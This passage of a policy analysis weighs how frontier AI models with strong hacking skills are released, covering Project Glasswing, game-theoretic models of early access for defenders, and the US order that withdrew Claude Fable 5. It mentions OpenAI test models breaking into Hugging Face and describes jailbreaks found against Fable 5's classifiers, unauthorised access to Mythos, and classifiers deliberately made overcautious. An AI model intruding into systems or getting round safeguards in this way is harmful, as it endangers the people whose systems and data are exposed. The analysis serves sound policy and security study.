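Marginal risk depends on what others have already released. The replaceability argument is about what they will release even if the developer holds back.

The same example can test it. Let q be the probability that a rival publishes the same model in the first period, whatever the developer does. If the rival does, the world gets the expected value of 0.5 either way, and the developer's patience achieves nothing. If the rival doesn't, waiting gains 0.45 as before. The expected gain from waiting is therefore

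0.45 × (1 − q)

If the rival is 80% likely to publish, the gain from waiting falls to 0.09, and if the rival is certain to publish, it falls to zero. The gain never becomes negative, so the prospect of a rival's release can make waiting useless but not, by itself, harmful.

The defender needs a further claim to justify publishing first. Waiting might have other drawbacks, such as losing revenue that would have paid for safety research, or the rival's version might be worse. Suppose the rival's version would be worth 0.2 less to the world, and the developer could prevent this loss by publishing first. With q at 80%, waiting would then gain 0.09 and lose 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so publishing first would be better.

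The assumption that publishing first would prevent the worse outcome is doubtful for open weights. A business might choose an American model over a Chinese one, as OpenAI hoped, but both stay available for download, so an attacker can pick whichever is easier to misuse.

The replaceability argument was strong for gpt-oss because models of roughly the same ability were already public. It is weaker for a model that is clearly ahead of the rest. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had made it pointless to restrict the best hacking models. But if open models are four to seven months behind, restricting the best ones can still leave several months to repair software. The argument can also be self-fulfilling, because a company that releases a model in the expectation that its rivals will do so gives them the same reason to release theirs.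 The unilateralist's curse makes it more likely that one of them will go first.

### A model of who gains from delay

These calculations treat the public as a single group, but a delay may hold up some people much longer than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this difference mathematically using three groups: sophisticated attackers such as states and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and the many separate people who defend computer systems.

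When a developer withholds its model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, build something similar or wait for a foreign release. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, given by a rate λ (lambda). The probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is then e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to that group, releasing it adds an expected

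q × e^(−λt)

to what the group can do at that date. (Here q is usefulness, not the probability in the previous example.)

In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so on average the attackers need about 1.05 years to find a substitute and the defenders about 1.43. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack one. If the model were equally useful to both, releasing it would therefore help defenders more than sophisticated attackers. But it could also give a dangerous tool to many opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model and so gain nearly its full usefulness.

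Commey then compares four policies by adding up benefits and harms over time, counting later ones for less. With the main example's numbers, the totals are:

| Policy | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, public weights after 1.72 years | −1.067 |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 |

In this model, safeguards on open weights help even though experts can remove them, because they deter some amateurs. Giving defenders the AI model first helps only if they can use it quickly. With these numbers, defenders have about a 72% chance of protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute. If defenders were much slower and attackers much faster, a one-year head start would succeed only 11% of the time.

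Commey chose these numbers for illustration, not from measurements, and then tried 2,048 other combinations. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, a defenders-first policy in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which combinations Commey included, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. With wider ranges of values, safeguarded open weights did best in 33.4% of combinations and controlled access in 32.3%.

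The ranking also depends heavily on how much benefit Commey assumes openness brings. Controlled access came first in 31.5% of the combinations with the smallest benefit and 6.5% of those with the largest. Commey's model also leaves out option value. It treats irreversibility as a fixed penalty, and the developer in it chooses a policy at the start and never learns anything that would change it. Even when defenders get the AI model first, the developer publishes on schedule whatever they discover. The analysis therefore can't show that publishing is better than waiting to learn more. It does give good reason to expect anyone who defends a delay to say which attackers it will hold up, and for how long.

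### Openness and the concentration of power

Publishing weights has benefits that hosted access can't fully provide. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss directly on the reasoning the models write out before answering, so that outsiders could study whether monitoring this reasoning reveals misbehaviour. The company also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in the models.

Defenders also sometimes need model weights they can run themselves. After OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder to analyse. They first tried leading hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands, so a safeguard against attackers hindered the victim. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the sensitive records in-house. As Commey points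 out, nobody compared the two methods under controlled conditions, and a hosted service could make exceptions for verified emergency teams.

Releasing weights also helps competition. A company that runs a model itself can't lose access when a supplier changes its prices or terms. Developers earn money from controlled access whether or not it makes anyone safer, so the public has some reason to be sceptical when developers cite safety to justify keeping weights private.

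The broadest objection to keeping model weights private is that it concentrates political power. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, made this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. Rules that demand such a guarantee will therefore confine the public to a limited service while a few companies keep the full model. Those companies can use it to build better models faster than anyone else, which widens the gap. Howard fears that they, and anyone who steals the weights from them, could become more powerful than any state. He would rather regulate harmful uses, protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and let everyone defend themselves with the best tools.

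This is a serious argument, and it gets stronger as models improve, but so does the argument against publishing. Howard's analogy with open-source software, where many people find and fix flaws, works best when a fix can reach everyone quickly. It works less well for biology, where a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

The release of gpt-oss also did little about the imbalance that worries Howard. OpenAI kept its best models to itself, and two days after releasing gpt-oss it released GPT-5 only as a hosted service. Weights alone don't give people equal power either. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, which is more than most small organisations can obtain.

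Howard is right that a concentration of power might be as hard to reverse as a release of weights. In the two-period example, waiting would then also do harm by entrenching a few companies, and if the expected damage from one period's delay exceeded 0.45, publishing at once would be better. A delay of a few months is unlikely to do that much damage, particularly while rivals are publishing models nearly as good, but a permanent ban on publishing powerful models could. Howard's argument is therefore mainly an argument against such a ban, and against licences that only the largest companies could obtain. It is a much weaker objection to holding weights back for a few months to finish testing.

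## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: access for defenders first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with exceptional hacking skills, and said it had no plans to offer it to the public. Whereas OpenAI had delayed gpt-oss for a few weeks to finish its own tests, Anthropic held its model back so that other people could repair their software first. Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

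A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

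### Why Anthropic held it back

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers looked for these flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and wrote a report, which another copy of the model then checked. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

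Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could also find flaws but rarely exploit them. Given known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Almost every Mythos Preview success relied on the same two flaws, and without them its success rate fell below 5%, so the total overstates the model's versatility. Still, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

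Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will use them to remove flaws before software ships. In the short run, attackers might gain more, because so much old software has never been checked this way. Anthropic also expected other companies to build similar models soon, within six to 12 months by its June estimate. It agreed with critics of withholding that rivals would catch up, but still thought a delay worthwhile because defenders could use the time.

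Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the company to restrict the model. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its report on the model that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. Less careful managers could therefore have released the model without breaking the company's rules.

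Anthropic may have broken a different rule in the framework, one that requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of doing so late. Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April, but its own announcement says many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

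### Who got access

Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch. They included the three big cloud providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), Apple, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, several security and networking firms, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million of free use of the model, and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

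Later in April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity. A company spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint." Some federal agencies also wanted access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes talks that continued despite the Pentagon's bitter dispute with the company.

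On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this strong. A week later the company released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards.

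### How exceptional was the model?

AISI, the British government's AI testing body, found a real advance in Mythos Preview's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

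Others doubted that the model was special at finding flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that the model beat others at this (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The start-up AISLE showed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. Recognising a flaw is easier if someone has already pointed to the right piece of code, so that test doesn't show that small models would have found the flaws by themselves.

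Curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, offers a better comparison because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five problems, but only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reconciles much of this evidence by separating the two skills. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure how well models write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had called its equal, was about three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had relied on tests of an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

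Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% in May. Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was than earlier models at finding flaws, because Anthropic was paying for a great deal of searching at the time. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits, meaning complete attacks. This is a good answer to the doubts about finding flaws, because attackers need exploits, whereas defenders can often repair a flaw without one. A working exploit does help defenders tell real flaws from false alarms, but restricting the model still made sense even if older models could find most of the same flaws.

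### What the head start achieved

Mozilla had the clearest success. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. In its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. It did not say how many they had fixed.

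Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and has published much more about these. Outside security firms check some of the findings before Anthropic reports them, but Anthropic has sent most of its reports to the software's maintainers without that check, and some of those may be false alarms. Coopersmith (2026) copied the early totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

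| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Companies that used Anthropic's public model Opus 4.7 on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to wait for outside volunteers.

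In September, five months after the launch, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck calculated that maintainers had fixed only 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8% (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). This figure covers only the open-source scans, not the partners' own code, and more than 90% of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer who could fix them. Garrity also used Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the company's summary gave 421 patches at the time, or 1.6%.

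Garrity had another reason to doubt the headline numbers. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% as serious. If Claude's ratings of the partners' flaws were equally inflated, the true number of serious ones would be well below 10,000.

Outsiders can check only some of these claims. For flaws it couldn't yet describe, Anthropic published hashes, which are short codes calculated from its reports. When it later publishes a report, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the report when it published the hash, but not that the flaw is dangerous. Schneier objected that the company was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but doing so also made it hard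 for outsiders to judge whether the restriction was necessary.

There is little evidence yet about whether the programme prevented attacks. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that by July, VulnCheck knew of one attack that used any of the 126 Glasswing vulnerabilities in public databases. That is close to the usual rate for all vulnerabilities, and one case is too few to draw a conclusion either way.

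### Uninvited users on the first day

The restriction failed almost immediately. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that they had guessed the model's online location. According to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The company also said it had found no sign that the intruders had affected its own core systems.

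These users did not have the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. But defenders have a head start only while attackers lack the model, and if a few hobbyists could guess its address, a foreign intelligence service might have guessed it too. Restricted release depends on the security of every organisation with access, including little-known contractors.

### A game about how long to wait

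*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) uses game theory to work out how long defenders should have a model before everyone else. The game has a lab, a defender and an attacker, and each round lasts a week.

1. The lab chooses a window. The defender gets the new model at once, and the attacker has to use the previous one until the window closes. A window of zero is a public release. The lab can also keep the new model from both of them.
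2. Each week, the defender and the attacker each try one step. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit. Once a patch is out, the attacker can instead compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.
3. Each step, apart from shipping, succeeds with a probability that depends on which model the player has. A player who fails can try again the next week.
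4. Once the attacker has an exploit, each week of attack does one unit of damage, multiplied by the share of users who have not installed the patch. That share falls steadily to zero over the nine weeks after shipping.
5. Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week to find how both sides would play. This gives the defender's welfare, which is always negative because it consists of damage and small costs.
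6. The lab picks the window that makes its own payoff largest:

payoff = defender's welfare − (cost of a week's delay × weeks of delay)

The probabilities explain why a head start helps. A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 0.31 chance of finding a given flaw each week and then a 0.26 chance of building the exploit, so the two steps take 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same calculation for the other steps and for Opus 4.6 gives these averages for a single flaw:

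| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, both speed up, but the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 weeks to about three because the defender has more steps to complete and the new model improved most at building exploits. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out about a week and a half before the exploit. Welfare therefore depends more on the gap between the two sides than on how good the models are. Moving both sides from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos Preview raises the defender's welfare only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks become more frequent.

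Landolt and colleagues first solved the game with one vulnerability for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. They repeated this 150 times with different probabilities drawn from the range of their estimates. Giving defenders the model first was best in 95% of the draws. The median best window was 12 weeks, and the middle 80% of draws fell between nine and 15 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, the defender's welfare rose by 2.17 on average (range 0.66 to 3.66), and attacks fell by 23%.

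With two vulnerabilities and the central estimates, the best early-access window was 24 weeks. Welfare rose by 3.48, and the frequency of attacks fell from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic's partners had nine weeks between the announcement and the release of Fable 5, plus any time they had before the announcement. The comparison is loose because Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking, which the public model in the game lacks.

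### Does the game resemble the real world?

These window lengths are not much of a guide in practice. Adding a second vulnerability doubled the best window, and the game becomes too large to solve with more than three, whereas Anthropic's partners had thousands. Landolt and colleagues also had no data on the penalty for delay, so they picked a value at which the lab faces a real trade-off. Their more important claim, that some head start is better than none, rests on several assumptions.

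The defender in the game can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw, but real defenders often learn of an exploit only when someone uses it on them. Landolt and colleagues reply that this assumption makes the defender stronger than in real life, and that the benefit comes from the gap in ability rather than from what the defender can see. That is plausible, but they did not solve a version in which the attacker's progress is hidden and the defender might spend much of the head start on flaws that no attacker had noticed.

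The probabilities are also estimates. Landolt and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each estimated the chances after reading the results of hacking and programming tests and the developers' own reports. Their disagreement set the range used in the 150 draws. But five characters played by one model share its mistakes, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, and 95% is too high. Still, a head start also came out best in at least 80% of draws for each of the three earlier model changes in the study, so the result does not depend on the exact figures for Mythos Preview.

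The game's most important assumption is that the defender can patch in time. Its outcome depends most strongly on how fast the defender writes and tests patches, and the defender who finds a flaw also fixes it. This describes Mozilla well but not open-source software, where Anthropic had the model and volunteers had to fix the flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, faster than in the game, but most of the flaws Anthropic reported were still unpatched in November. A longer head start would do little for maintainers who already receive more reports than they can handle.

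The head start also depends on attackers having only the old model until the window closes. The people in the private forum were not limited to the old model, and attackers could use GPT-5.5, which had already narrowed the gap. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs for later work. If a rival releases an equally good model in week five, the head start ends then, even if the first lab planned a longer one.

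### The defenders who were left out

The game represents everyone with software to protect as one defender. In reality, Anthropic decided which defenders got the model. JPMorganChase had it from the start, while many European banks did not, and the French company Mistral began building a model for them. Anthropic turned down a request that came through a Chinese think tank. Brett Goldstein argued in the New York Times that the model put individuals and smaller teams at a disadvantage.

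Those left out still benefited somewhat. When Mozilla fixes Firefox or the Linux Foundation helps fix Linux, everyone who installs the new version is safer. But nobody outside a bank can repair the software that the bank wrote for itself. Patches can also endanger people who are slow to install them, because an attacker can study the patch to find the flaw. In the game with two vulnerabilities, up to 54% of the attacker's exploits come from studying patches when users install them slowly. Small hospitals and town councils are likely to be slow because they have few technical staff.

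Even so, most of those left out were probably safer than if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, including attackers. Their better complaint is that a private company they had no part in choosing decided whose systems to protect first.

Anthropic told Axios that computing capacity was not a constraint, so it couldn't justify limiting access by scarcity, as a hospital with too few ventilators could. Its justification has to be that every additional user makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. Widening access to make it fairer therefore also increases the danger for everyone, including those who gain access.

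This justifies a short list but not any particular one. Anthropic considered how many people an attack could affect, which is reasonable if the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible. But that criterion favours large companies and puts the main bank of a small country far down the list, even if the country could hardly function without it. Anthropic also had commercial interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all partners from the first day, sell access to its models through their cloud services, and participants would have to pay once the free use ran out. These interests are a reason to want someone else to choose, though they don't show favouritism.

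The White House acted as a check on Anthropic, but it pushed for fewer users, and it is accountable only to Americans. A European bank could not appeal to either the company or the White House.

### Praise, and the other options

Several officials outside the United States nevertheless praised Anthropic for limiting access, including Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, and Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. Lagarde's praise carries some weight because European banks were among those left out. However, praising the limit does not mean these officials agreed with Anthropic's choice of who got access.

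The programmer Simon Willison, who had no part in the programme, also thought the restriction necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi argued that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 rested on a general fear of the unknown, whereas selling Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers ways into "essentially all the software on Earth". AISI's cautious findings don't support a claim that broad, but Epoch AI also expected wide access to cause many more successful attacks unless people patched software much faster.

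Anthropic could have kept the model to itself. That would have favoured nobody, but Firefox would have kept its 271 flaws until another model found them, perhaps one used by an attacker. Anthropic could also have done all the searching itself and sent everyone reports, which would have been fairer and reduced the risk of leaks. But it took this approach with most open-source projects, and their repairs went slowest. Organisations that can search and repair their own code seem to get more from the model than from a list of its findings.

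The remaining option was for somebody neutral to choose the partners. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be the best place for such work. No such body existed, and setting one up could have taken much of the six to 12 months before rivals caught up. Anthropic was therefore justified in choosing the first 50 partners itself, but urgency becomes a weaker excuse with every month that it keeps choosing. On 6 October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, to which security professionals can apply. Applying is fairer than waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

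## Claude Fable 5, 2026: a release withdrawn on government orders

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 and hoped to offer everyone a model of that class once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it judged its safeguards strong enough and released Claude Fable 5. Its Project Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the safeguards against hacking. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreigners, and the company switched them off for everyone.

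According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, people could have used the model to do serious damage without safeguards. The most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so they also flagged some harmless requests, but more than 95% of sessions never triggered one.

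Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would unlock a wide range of forbidden uses. They didn't find one, although AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic disclosed this and said it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it would catch attackers before they could use them widely.

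American officials had also helped to test the safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examines unreleased models under voluntary agreements. SecureWorld reported in May that every major American developer took part and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments (*Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*). Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

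### The order of 12 June

In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

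At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence, "until further notice", before giving any foreign person access to the models, wherever that person was (Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by ten o'clock it had taken both models offline for everyone.

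Lutnick cited a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule meant to keep American goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The Commerce Department had also long advised companies that letting a customer use software over the internet was not an export.

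Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that foreigners could copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. The essay finds this weak because export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country already exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though experts can sometimes reverse-engineer it. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled.

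### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The company argued that if such a narrow finding were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one.

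David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public account from the government's side in a post on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety, although it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. In his view, a bypass that let people operate such a weapon was serious by definition. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic would not cooperate with "a reasonable safety request". A senior official told Politico that the order was a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us" (IAPP's *The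 global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

Later tests mostly support Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same vulnerabilities. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had left out. But all eight models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though it had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. By then, more than 80 security executives and experts had asked officials to lift the order.

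The marginal risk of this jailbreak was therefore close to zero. Officials could still worry that someone would use a similar technique to reach the model's more dangerous abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that one official told Axios other companies' models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. That is a sensible reason to take any bypass of Fable 5 more seriously than a bypass of a weaker model. However, Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many tasks that were probably harmless, so getting the model to do one of them is weak evidence that anyone could reach its more dangerous abilities.

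Both accounts of whether Anthropic refused to cooperate may be accurate. A source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning that officials saw a threat to national security. It could hardly have built a fix in that time. But it could have taken Fable 5 down for a few days while it talked to the government, and it chose not to because it thought the demand unreasonable. Sacks's charge of inconsistency has some merit, because Anthropic had said publicly that this class of model was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards and was now asking officials to trust its judgement that a gap in those safeguards didn't matter.

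The jailbreak also can't explain the whole order, because the order covered Mythos 5, which had no hacking safeguards to bypass. Anthropic had removed them for its partners. Herrera and Nolan describe another grievance, which the Washington Post had reported. Officials had approved access to Mythos for 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told the government that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

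In July, Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). If so, Anthropic was at a disadvantage, because Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, so the company could respond only to the jailbreak.

### The conditions of return

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, along with the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

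Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that finding applied to the old safeguards too, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model had been too dangerous to leave online.

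*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists what Lutnick's letter of 30 June required. Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls if the company broke these promises or "should circumstances change". He did not define such circumstances or offer the company notice, a hearing or an appeal.

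Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power to help them. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. If officials and Anthropic had shared such a scale on 12 June, they would have been judging the jailbreak by the same criteria, though this would not have settled whether officials could trust the company.

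### A voluntary system

The government already had a gentler, voluntary plan. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the NSA would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and to choose those partners together with officials. News reports often described this as 30 days before public release, but the partners would get the model before the public did, so the government could see it even earlier.

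The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The directive against Anthropic did not strictly contradict this, since Lutnick relied on export law. But in July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. Statements like this make it hard to call the system voluntary.

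According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. On 26 June the company opened the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners. OpenAI submitted the partners' names and the government cleared them, although the company's own tests had put the model below the "Critical" level for hacking. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. But in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" and that it expected a general release within weeks.

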